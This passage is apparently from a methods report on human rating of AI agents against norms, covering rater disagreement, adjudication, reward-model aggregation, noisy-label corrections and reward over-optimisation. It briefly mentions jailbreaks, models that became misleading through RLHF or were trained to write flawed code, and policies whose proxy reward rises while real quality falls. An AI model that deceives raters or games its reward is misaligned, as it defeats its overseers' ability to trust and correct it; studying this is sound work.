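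Reviewers mostly agree on whether an agent succeeded. In *OSReward* (2026), three people were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 computer-use records, with an alpha of about 0.80. Reviewers agree much less on which step caused a failure. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer-science students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

Agreement about success doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful records from an older benchmark and found that 8 were failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a phone screenshot. The paper also found that an AI verifier matched human labels less well on how the agent had worked than on the result. This is a concern for norms because they often apply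 to how an agent reaches a result.

For the savings agent, the developer could use software to pick out every step that touches money and ask raters to judge each one. Raters should also read a random sample of the remaining steps, because the agent can give advice in an email or a note in a shared document without touching an account.

### Testing an aid before adopting it

An aid that helps raters in one setting can mislead them in another, so developers should test it on their own rule, records and raters. Someone who knows the financial rule well takes real records and plants violations in them, such as a share tip in an email or a fund that the agent chooses without being asked. They pair each altered record with a clean version that also deals with money, so that raters can't succeed by flagging everything that mentions money. The developer then randomly assigns raters to work with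 or without the aid, under the same time limit and pay. No rater sees both versions of a record.

Suppose two aids produce these results:

| | Planted violations detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 10% |
| Aid A | 80% | 10% |
| Aid B | 80% | 30% |

Aid A is worth keeping, but aid B may only have made raters more willing to flag replies. If 16% of replies break the rule, as in Sparrow's financial ratings, 1,000 replies contain 160 violations. Unaided raters would catch 96 of them and wrongly flag 84 other replies. With aid B, they would catch 128 and wrongly flag 252, so most of their flags would be wrong.

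The developer should also look separately at cases where the aid pointed to the right verdict and cases where it didn't, because raters who trust the aid too much can still do well on average. If the aid rarely makes mistakes, the developer needs to plant some in the test.

Small trials can't settle the matter. The developer needs about 150 verdicts on planted violations from each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in detection from 60% to 75%. If the true false-alarm rate is 10% in both groups, ruling out a rise of more than five points takes about 450 verdicts on clean records from each group.

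Planted violations may be easier to spot than those a trained policy produces. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that uses a model's internal activity worked well on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on models that had become misleading through RLHF. The test should therefore include outputs from the current policy that an expert has checked without a time limit. It should also be repeated as the policy changes and raters gain experience, because raters in Jain's study stopped benefiting, with practice, from quotations that had helped them earlier.

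## Deciding what to do when raters disagree

Raters still disagree when the rule is carefully drafted and the records are complete. One of them may have skimmed the reply, or they may read the rule differently, know different facts or hold different values. The developer needs to find out which cause applies, because the remedies conflict. A majority vote cancels careless mistakes but also overrules people with a reasonable objection, while a method that preserves differences of opinion also preserves careless mistakes.

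### Finding the cause

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater skims past a share tip in the last line | The rater changes the verdict on a second look | Vote |
| Unclear wording | One rater thinks the financial rule covers debt, another only investment | Both keep their verdicts but explain the rule differently | Redraft |
| Missing information | Only one rater saw the earlier message about an inheritance | Verdicts converge once both see the same record | Inform |
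| Differing values | Under a rule against insults, a joke about priests offends one rater and not another | Both agree on the facts and on what the rule says, and still differ | Represent |

A developer can check for the causes of disagreement in order on a sample of disputed replies. First, the raters judge each reply again without seeing each other's verdicts. Those who still disagree quote the sentence their verdict was based on and explain the rule in their own words, and then they read the full record. The developer checks for differing values last because people can easily mistake a misreading for a difference in values.

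Raters' explanations can reveal a consistent misreading that repeating the question would not. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset that collects reasons on a larger scale. Participants wrote criteria for what they wanted the model to do and avoid on each prompt, which helps show whether they differed over, say, caution or directness.

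In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) decide how to treat disagreement by the type of task rather than item by item. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Classifying images allows some real ambiguity. Identifying sexist or political language draws on people's own beliefs, so they would keep the disagreement as information. They also warn against forcing agreement through detailed definitions. Researchers at UCLA once defined television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* was put in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

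That warning applies when the developer wants to know what the public considers violent. It matters less for the financial rule, because the company may define "advice" more broadly than most people would. But a single rule can produce every kind of disagreement in the table, so the type of task gives only a first guess at which kind is present.

### What causes most disagreements

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of the causes of disagreement. The researchers examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot replies. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. The researchers developed ten categories of cause and applied them to 50 new disagreements from each dataset, sometimes assigning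 several causes to one disagreement.

| Difference between the replies | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and not raters' mistakes, but their figures show only that taste is a plausible explanation. None of the ten categories covers raters' mistakes, since the "errors" are faults in the replies. The researchers looked in each pair for a difference that could have divided people, and two replies nearly always differ in length or format. They could therefore have found such a difference even when a rater was simply tired. Differences in length and format also shouldn't affect verdicts on the financial rule, so disputes about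 rules probably have a different mix of causes.

### When a vote helps

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of yes-or-no verdicts, make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on every kind of reply. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad p \approx 0.84$$

A majority of three such raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

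$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

If two equally accurate raters choose between two labels, make errors independently, and agree about 73% of the time, each could be right either 84% or 16% of the time. In the first case, a majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. In the second, a majority of three would be right only 7% of the time. The developer needs some items with known answers to tell which case applies.

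The benefit of adding raters also shrinks quickly if they share an error. Suppose all raters misjudge the same 10% of replies, perhaps because a disclaimer misleads them, and err independently on the rest. If agreement is still 73%, a single rater is right 73% of the time and a majority of three is right 82% of the time. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

When raters differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less reliable than the best rater alone. If one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right only about 85% of the time.

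A split vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. With three raters who are each right 84% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right more than 99% of the time. A two-to-one verdict is right 84% of the time, the same as a single rater's, because two opposing votes cancel out. When violations are rare, a split vote that finds one is even less reliable. If 16% of replies break the rule, as in Sparrow's financial ratings, a two-to-one vote for "broken" is right only about half the time, while a two-to-one vote for "not broken" is right about 96% of the time. A developer who can recheck only some of the split votes should start with those that found a violation.

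### Adjudication

In adjudication, someone settles a disagreement with a further, reasoned judgment. Kraus and Kroll list two common forms: the raters discuss each disputed item, or another person makes an independent judgment to break the tie. Discussion helps raters notice a sentence that one of them missed, but a confident rater may wear down a hesitant one. An independent judge avoids this problem if they decide before seeing how each rater voted.

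A third rater only needs to see disputed replies. With 1,000 replies and 73% agreement, two raters disagree on 270. Sending only those to a third rater gives the same result as taking the majority of three on every reply, with 2,270 verdicts instead of 3,000. If the third rater is an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 93% to about 96%. Most of the remaining mistakes are among the 730 replies on which the first two raters agreed, where about 26 verdicts are wrong. The adjudicator should also check a sample of these agreed replies.

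The right adjudicator depends on the dispute. The person who wrote the financial rule can say what it was meant to cover, but a doctor should judge whether a dose is dangerous. The rule's author has no special authority to decide whether a remark demeans a religious group the author doesn't belong to. Adjudicators also have limited time. When OpenAI compared public opinion with its specification, the people who knew the intended interpretation could supply it only during internal review, because they couldn't have judged the hundreds of thousands of rankings involved.

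A ruling is only useful to later raters if it comes with a reason. Suppose two raters disagree over the reply "Mathematically, the credit card comes first", given to a user who has a card debt and a car loan. The adjudicator's record might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Argument that it's allowed | It states the result of a calculation |
| Argument that it breaks the rule | It tells the user which debt to repay first |
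| Ruling | Broken |
| Reason | "Comes first" ranks the user's options, and the rule allows calculations only if they don't say which option to take |
| Allowed neighbour | "The card charges 22% and the loan charges 6%" |
| Not decided | Replies in which the user has already chosen the card and asks how to pay it off |

The neighbouring case keeps raters from concluding that any mention of a credit card is forbidden. The last entry keeps them from applying the ruling to cases the adjudicator never considered. The developer can then add the pair to the tutorial and to the items with known answers, and have earlier verdicts on similar replies rechecked. Without rechecking, the training data will contain both the old reading and the new one. If raters need many rulings on the same phrase, or two rulings conflict, the rule needs redrafting.

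There is little direct evidence on how well adjudication works for norms. If the adjudicator misunderstands the rule, everyone who learns from the examples will misunderstand it the same way, so a second person should occasionally decide the same cases without seeing the adjudicator's rulings.

### What ordinary training does with differing values

When raters disagree because of their values, standard reward models combine their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater was. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by Borda count, a score long studied in voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another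 reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

Suppose a user asks whether to use a bonus to pay off credit card debt or buy shares. Reply A explains both options and recommends neither. Reply B explains both and adds that most people in the user's position pay off the card first. Reply C only tells the user to pay off the card. Sixty percent of raters dislike being steered and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% want guidance, preferably with reasons, and rank them B, C, A.

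| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply B gets the highest score, although a majority of raters prefer A to both B and C. Without C in the comparison, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The winner therefore depends on whether raters are shown C, a reply that nobody ranks first and that was included only because the model happened to produce it.

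Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% who favour A ranked the replies A, C, B instead of giving their true ranking of A, B, C, then A would score 60%, C 50% and B 40%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but they don't show that raters act on it. Most contractors have no stake in the outcome and don't know how others will vote, though an organised group giving public feedback might have both a stake and that knowledge.

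The method also ignores how much an outcome matters to each person. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. That saves most users a little time but may deprive the others of their chance to pay for college. If mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%, it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

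Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably recover that average from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings can express strength of feeling, but people use scales differently, and a system that follows the strongest feelings may serve fanatics. Raters' mistakes are a less serious problem. The researchers show that if mistakes affect all replies in the same way, ordinary reward learning still puts the replies in the right average order.

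### Why a norm may not be a matter for averaging

Reply B tells the user what most people in their position do, so it breaks the redrafted financial rule. Training would favour it over Reply A, which keeps the rule and which most raters preferred. A better voting method would select Reply A, but only because 60% of these raters happened to dislike being steered. With different raters, the same method would select a reply that breaks the rule.

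A company may have good reasons to drop a rule against share tips that 70% of its raters find silly, but the rule applies until it does. Averaging is even less suitable for norms that protect a minority, because a slur that hurts one group in twenty is still harmful when the other nineteen find it acceptable. A compromise can also satisfy neither side. Some people want a chatbot to refuse questions about self-harm and others want it to answer with care, but hardly anyone wants a brief, cold answer halfway between the two.

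A norm can still take people's preferences into account. For example, a rule against disrespect has to depend partly on what people find disrespectful. But someone must decide whose reactions count and how many of them are enough, and anyone who averages the ratings is making that decision by default.

### How far people's values differ

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, whose participants came from 75 countries, none of the 21 language models was most people's first choice. Even the best model for the US sample was ranked first only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random. The disagreement may be shallower than these figures suggest, because random choice among four would give 25%, and someone who ranks a reply second may be quite happy with it.

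PRISM's more useful result concerns who chooses the model. The researchers drew small groups of participants, used each group's ratings to select a model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 white participants seemed to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but they suited non-white participants worse, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

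In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. The researchers note that most of the variation was bound to come from the prompts because they had chosen ones ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Still, a developer can't infer a person's harm rating from their demographics. All the raters were in the United States, which also limits how much cultural difference the study could find.

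DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings, has several raters for each conversation and records their demographics, so it allows similar comparisons for whole conversations. However, Li and colleagues note that its conversations, unlike the cases in PluriHarms, were not deliberately chosen to divide people.

In a much larger study from Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies to express opposing values, such as faith and tradition against a secular outlook, or a balance between them. People within each country differed widely, although the average preference was close to balanced. The 21 language models tested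 in English nearly always gave secular replies that stressed personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the fourth reply, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model, so the figure may understate how satisfied people are with such replies.

The study also shows that replies often leave out some views, which raters then can't choose, and no treatment of disagreement can fix this afterwards. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included a traditional reply. The share rose to 60% when the researchers instead asked one model to write four replies that represented diverse values. They used this method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on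 a single question.

Surveys are a cheaper way to reach people whom no rating project has reached. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from a values survey covering 92 countries into artificial comparisons between chatbot replies. This widens coverage, but a model has to infer how people would judge a chatbot's replies from their answers to different questions, such as what a chatbot may tell a parent from an opinion about how to raise children.

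### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Because an ordinary reward model's single score hides how divided raters were, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict a spread of scores instead. In one version, each reply gets an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

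where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The developer can use the spread to flag divisive replies or to be cautious. Suppose one reply has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 2.5 and 3. The second has the better average, but the lowest 1% of its scores fall below about −4.5, compared with 0.8 for the first. A cautious policy would choose the first.

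The researchers tried this on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
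| Ordinary, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts a spread, uses the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts a spread, uses the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores didn't help on its own, but choosing responses by the low end of the spread halved the failures on jailbreaks. The model trained only on harmlessness did far better still, but it was no better than guessing at judging helpfulness. If the developer knows which question each rater answered, the more obvious solution is to keep the two kinds of judgment separate, as Sparrow's team did, and to use a predicted spread only for differences between raters that nobody recorded.

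In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could recognise pairs on which raters had strongly disagreed. Ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. Models that predicted a spread of scores reached 0.55 to 0.65. Of these, the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored lowest on both datasets, and it was clearly worse than ordinary models at predicting which reply people preferred. On each dataset, the model that best recognised disputes predicted preferences about as well as ordinary models or slightly worse, but a developer who relied on it to find disputed pairs would still miss many.

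A jury model predicts how individual people or groups would judge a reply, then combines the predictions according to a panel the developer has chosen. Suppose 80% of a targeted group finds a remark insulting and 20% of everyone else does. If the group makes up 5% of the raters, only 23% of all raters object. If it holds eight of the twelve seats on a jury, the expected share of jurors who object is 60%. The main advantage of this method is that it makes the choice of whose judgment counts visible. The danger is stereotyping, because traits explained little in PluriHarms and a predicted "view of Black women" could be far from what many Black women think. Li and colleagues warn against generalising from traits to individuals.

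Personalisation means learning each person's own standard, which avoids speaking for groups. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's harm ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it was given the average of everyone's ratings instead. Some of the gain may come from learning that a person habitually gives high numbers, which isn't a difference in values. Collecting the ratings is also a practical problem, since few users would rate 100 prompts first.

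A personal standard is reasonable for tone or crude language in a private conversation. It makes less sense where a norm protects other people, or protects users from their own wishes. The financial rule, for example, exists to protect the users most eager for share tips. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* raises the same objection to following preferences in general, since people may want things that harm them or conflict with what others need.

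### Voting rules and public input

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers alternatives to the Borda count. In the bonus example, A wins if the developer counts first choices or picks the reply that beats each of the others head to head. B wins if the aim is to upset as few people as possible, since nobody ranks it last. With other preferences, the majorities can form a cycle, so that no reply beats all the others. Mathematics can show what each rule does, but not whether a majority's first choice matters more than a minority's strong objection.

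Asking the public about the specification moves the dispute from individual replies to the rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on such an attempt with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the specification, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts, explained the rankings, and wrote criteria for good answers. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the specification, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

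OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording raised agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the specification already intended, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals after internal review, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

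The 80% figure is weaker support for the specification than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying the specification may have agreed with people partly because it had learned from human preferences. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees, and OpenAI left disagreement among participants for later research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

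The exercise was also closer to an opinion poll than to deliberation. Participants judged replies on their own and didn't weigh one consideration against another, such as access to erotica against children's safety. Group discussion might have produced different answers, and it would have let participants hear why a rule exists before rejecting it.

### Whether a minority judgment is signal or error

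Li and colleagues object to treating dissent as noise because a majority label discards real differences between people, and *Diverging Preferences* makes the same objection. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that a method can't represent someone's values if their answer never expressed any, and PRISM and PluriHarms include raters who contradict themselves. When a reward model predicts a wide spread of ratings for a reply, the cause might be moral disagreement or inattentive raters.

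Both arguments can be right about different answers in the same dataset. Kraus and Kroll take roughly this position. They defend disagreement on subjective questions but reject the idea that every answer deserves equal standing, because every dataset contains some mistakes. A developer can't tell whether a dissenting answer is a mistake from the number of raters who gave it. If one rater in ten disagrees, that rater may be the only one who noticed the recommendation in the last line, or the only one who forgot the exception for general questions.

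If a dissenting rater reviews their rating, keeps it and gives a reason that fits the rule, the developer should treat the dissent as a possible fault in the rule or in the majority's reading, even if only one person holds it. If the dissenter changes their mind or can't point to anything in the reply, a majority vote is good enough. Disagreement between groups of raters deserves particular care, since people who are the usual targets of an insult may recognise it when others don't. But the developer should still check that both groups saw the same conversation and understood the question in the same way.

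### Who is entitled to set the norm

Developers have a reasonable claim to set many norms themselves. They are responsible for the product, and they can see risks that someone rating a single conversation can't. OpenAI gave this reason for not simply adopting what its participants preferred. For example, tailoring a political message to one person may look harmless, but a chatbot that does this for millions could sway an election.

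The case against letting a company settle disagreements between raters is that it also has commercial interests, and its rules affect people who never agreed to them. Consulting the public only partly addresses this. When OpenAI did so, it chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it said that changes were less likely at the highest levels of its specification. It also conceded that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but people who can only advise don't have control. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* makes a similar criticism of rating work, including its own. The people who provide the judgments rarely share in the profits, and being asked is of little use to them unless someone acts on their answers.

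Whether a developer is entitled to decide a norm alone probably depends on the norm. A company can decide for itself, within the law, that its chatbot won't give financial advice, because users who want advice can go elsewhere. It has a weaker claim to decide alone what counts as demeaning to a religious minority, or how a chatbot used by a billion people should discuss an election. For such norms, before consulting anyone, the developer should announce which parts of the rule are open to change and what result would change them. Otherwise it can accept the answers it likes and call the rest infeasible.

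## Training on imperfect ratings and testing the trained agent

Some training labels will be wrong, however carefully the developer drafted the rule and supervised the raters. The damage depends on how many are wrong, and even more on whether the errors are mostly in the same direction.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose raters compare two replies by how well they keep to the financial rule. One explains index funds and the other recommends one. Careful raters would choose the explanation with probability p, but a fraction e of all answers comes out the wrong way round, through misclicks or lapses of attention. The explanation wins if a rater meant to choose it and no flip occurred, or meant to choose the tip and a flip did:

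$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If p is 0.9 and the flip rate e is 0.2, the explanation wins 74% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry score gap, ln(p/(1−p)), falls from about 2.2 to 1.05. The explanation still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. But its lead over an even split is only 60% of its true size, so the developer needs nearly three times as many ratings (1/0.6²) to identify the winner with the same confidence.

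A smaller gap can also change what the agent does. Suppose the developer adds a helpfulness score that is 1.5 points higher for the tip. With clean labels, the explanation's total score is still 0.7 points higher than the tip's. With the flipped labels, it is 0.45 points lower, so training teaches the policy to give the tip.

Flips that all favour one kind of answer can reverse the ranking even when no other score affects it. If careful raters would choose the explanation with probability p, and a confident tone or some other bias turns a fraction a of its votes into votes for the tip, the explanation wins only p(1−a) of the time, assuming no votes flip the other way. At p = 0.6, randomly flipping 20% of all votes leaves the explanation ahead with 56%, but flipping 20% of only its own votes leaves it behind with 48%. At p = 0.9, one-way flips reverse the ranking only when a is more than 44%.

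### Estimating each rater's error rate

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates raters' accuracy without an answer key. It starts with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer, then counts how often each rater says "broken" when the provisional answer is "broken" and when it isn't. Next, it uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate raters. It repeats the counting and recalculation until the estimates stop changing.

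Suppose it finds that Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben and Chloe are each right 65% of the time. Ben and Chloe mark a reply as broken, and Ana doesn't. Ana's rating gives odds of 19 to 1 that the reply isn't broken, while the other two ratings together give odds of about 3.4 to 1 that it is. If broken and unbroken replies are equally common, there is about an 85% chance that Ana is right, even though she was outvoted.

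The method needs many ratings from each person. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to MultiPref's 227 raters and got an average reliability of 0.65. Some raters fell below 0.4, but most of them had labelled very few items.

A more serious problem is that the method measures how much each rater agrees with the others. If most raters forget the exception for general questions, those who remember it will look unreliable and lose influence, as they would with a faulty answer key. Items with known answers can anchor the estimates, provided some of them cover that exception.

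Weighting raters by reliability can do little when nearly all of them are inconsistent, and inconsistency may not be confined to a small group. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar items they had rated, and the median PluriHarms participant to about a third, though some of those differences were justified.

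### Reliability inside the Bradley-Terry formula

The reward model can also learn raters' reliability while it learns the scores. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, each rater j has a number, here called c, that multiplies the score gap:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c_j\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When the scores of two replies differ by 2.2, a rater whose c is 1 picks the better reply 90% of the time. A rater whose c is 0.5 picks it 75% of the time, and one whose c is 0 is guessing. A contractor who deliberately picks the worse reply has a negative c, and the model can still learn from that person's choices by treating each one as evidence for the other reply. Doubling everyone's c and halving all the scores would leave the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average c to 1.

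This formula describes a different kind of mistake from a random flip. When the gap is 5, a rater with a c of 0.5 chooses correctly 92% of the time, while one who flips 20% of their answers at random is correct 80% of the time. The formula suits raters who struggle with fine distinctions, while a flip rate suits those who click carelessly. Liu and colleagues point out that one number per person is restrictive, because the same rater may be reliable on some prompts, such as those about insults, and not on others, such as those about pensions. Newer models let this number vary with the type of prompt.

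### Correcting the loss for noise

Training minimises a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's predictions fit the labels worse. If the developer knows the flip rate, an adjustment to the loss can undo random flips on average. When the label is "A won", the developer replaces the ordinary loss L(A) with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(A) - e\,L(B)}{1-2e}$$

where L(B) is the loss the model would have had if the label had been "B won". At a flip rate of 20%, this is 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B). Suppose A is the right answer. Then 80% of labels are correct and 20% are flipped, and when the two kinds are averaged, the L(B) terms cancel and exactly L(A) remains. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this idea to direct preference optimisation in 2024. Christiano's team got a similar effect in 2017 by building a constant error rate into the reward model's predictions.

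Overestimating the flip rate, the share of ratings that are reversed by mistake, is dangerous because it exaggerates the raters' preference. Suppose raters truly prefer one option 90% of the time, but 20% of their ratings are flipped, so only 74% of the recorded ratings favor it. Correcting for the true flip rate of 20% recovers the 90%. Assuming a rate of 10% gives 80%, an overly cautious estimate, while assuming 25% gives 98% and increases the score gap between the two options from 2.2 to 3.9.

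The correction also works when ratings are flipped in only one direction, if the developer knows the error rate in each direction for the kind of reply being rated. An average error rate across all replies isn't enough, because it hides the higher rate for replies whose phrasing misleads raters. A developer who already knows that raters wrongly approve replies containing "many people in your position buy…" can relabel those replies instead of applying the correction.

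### Weighting by agreement

Huang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They estimate each rater's reliability as Dawid and Skene did, infer which reply was better, and discard comparisons that look like ties. They weight each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable raters agreed. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, a pair on which the raters are unanimous gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair that splits equally reliable raters three to two gets 0.51.

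RGPO was added to three training methods (DPO, SimPO and IPO) that otherwise used a simple vote, and tested with two small language models and two datasets. Of the 36 benchmark results, 32 rose (15 by a statistically significant amount) and four fell slightly. With DPO, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gains came with SimPO, where training without RGPO had gone badly wrong. On one dataset, RGPO raised the Llama model's unadjusted win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it scored before any of this training.

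Most of the DPO gain came from estimating reliability. The adjusted win rate was 37.5% with reliability estimates alone and 35.8% with the weights alone. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. All of these results concern helpfulness, so they don't show that the method teaches a rule more accurately.

Training can also weight each comparison by how strongly the rater says they prefer one reply. Wang and colleagues counted a "much better" rating three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, which raised a reward model's score on a standard test from 91.5 to 92.7.

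### Filtering, and what it throws away

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filter more aggressively in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, an AAAI paper. They train a first reward model on all the comparisons, measure the gap between the rewards it assigns to the two options in each pair, and keep only the pairs with the widest gaps. They argue that with a single label per pair, a 55% preference and a 95% preference both count as certain wins, and that this distorts training least when all the preferences are strong.

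They tested the filter on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They scored each trained model by how often GPT-4 judged its reply better than the one people had preferred in the original data.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
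| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The table somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because each figure for a subset is the best of several sizes that Lin and colleagues tried. Still, wide-gap data did better than random subsets at nearly every size. Performance generally dropped when they kept less than about half of the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference".

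For a norm, that simplification is the main danger. For example, one reply in a pair might say "index funds spread your money over many companies" and the other "most people your age do best with a cheap index fund". A first reward model that hasn't learned to distinguish them will give both about the same score, and the filter will discard a pair that could have corrected the model.

Filtering by agreement has the same effect. Suppose a fifth of the replies are borderline, and three raters judge each reply. Each rater is right 95% of the time on clear cases and 65% of the time on borderline ones. Keeping only unanimous verdicts retains 86% of the clear cases but 32% of the borderline ones, so borderline cases fall from 20% of the data to about 8%. About one in seven of the remaining borderline verdicts is wrong.

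Statistical theory also supports keeping close comparisons. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1−p), other things being equal, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first option. A pair that splits raters evenly gives about 25 times as much information as one on which 99% agree. This assumes that raters split because the options are close in quality, not because they were inattentive or read the rule differently. The calculation doesn't contradict Lin's results, which come from noisy data with one label per pair, but it is a reason to adjudicate contested pairs and keep them in the training data.

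### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

Correct labels don't guarantee a good agent, because the reward model is still an imperfect copy of the raters. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that people care about falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard demonstration. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. When the policy simply picked the best of n replies, the gold score followed

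$$d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

where d is the square root of the policy's statistical distance from its starting point, and α and γ depend on the reward model and its data. The peak comes at d = α/2γ. Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

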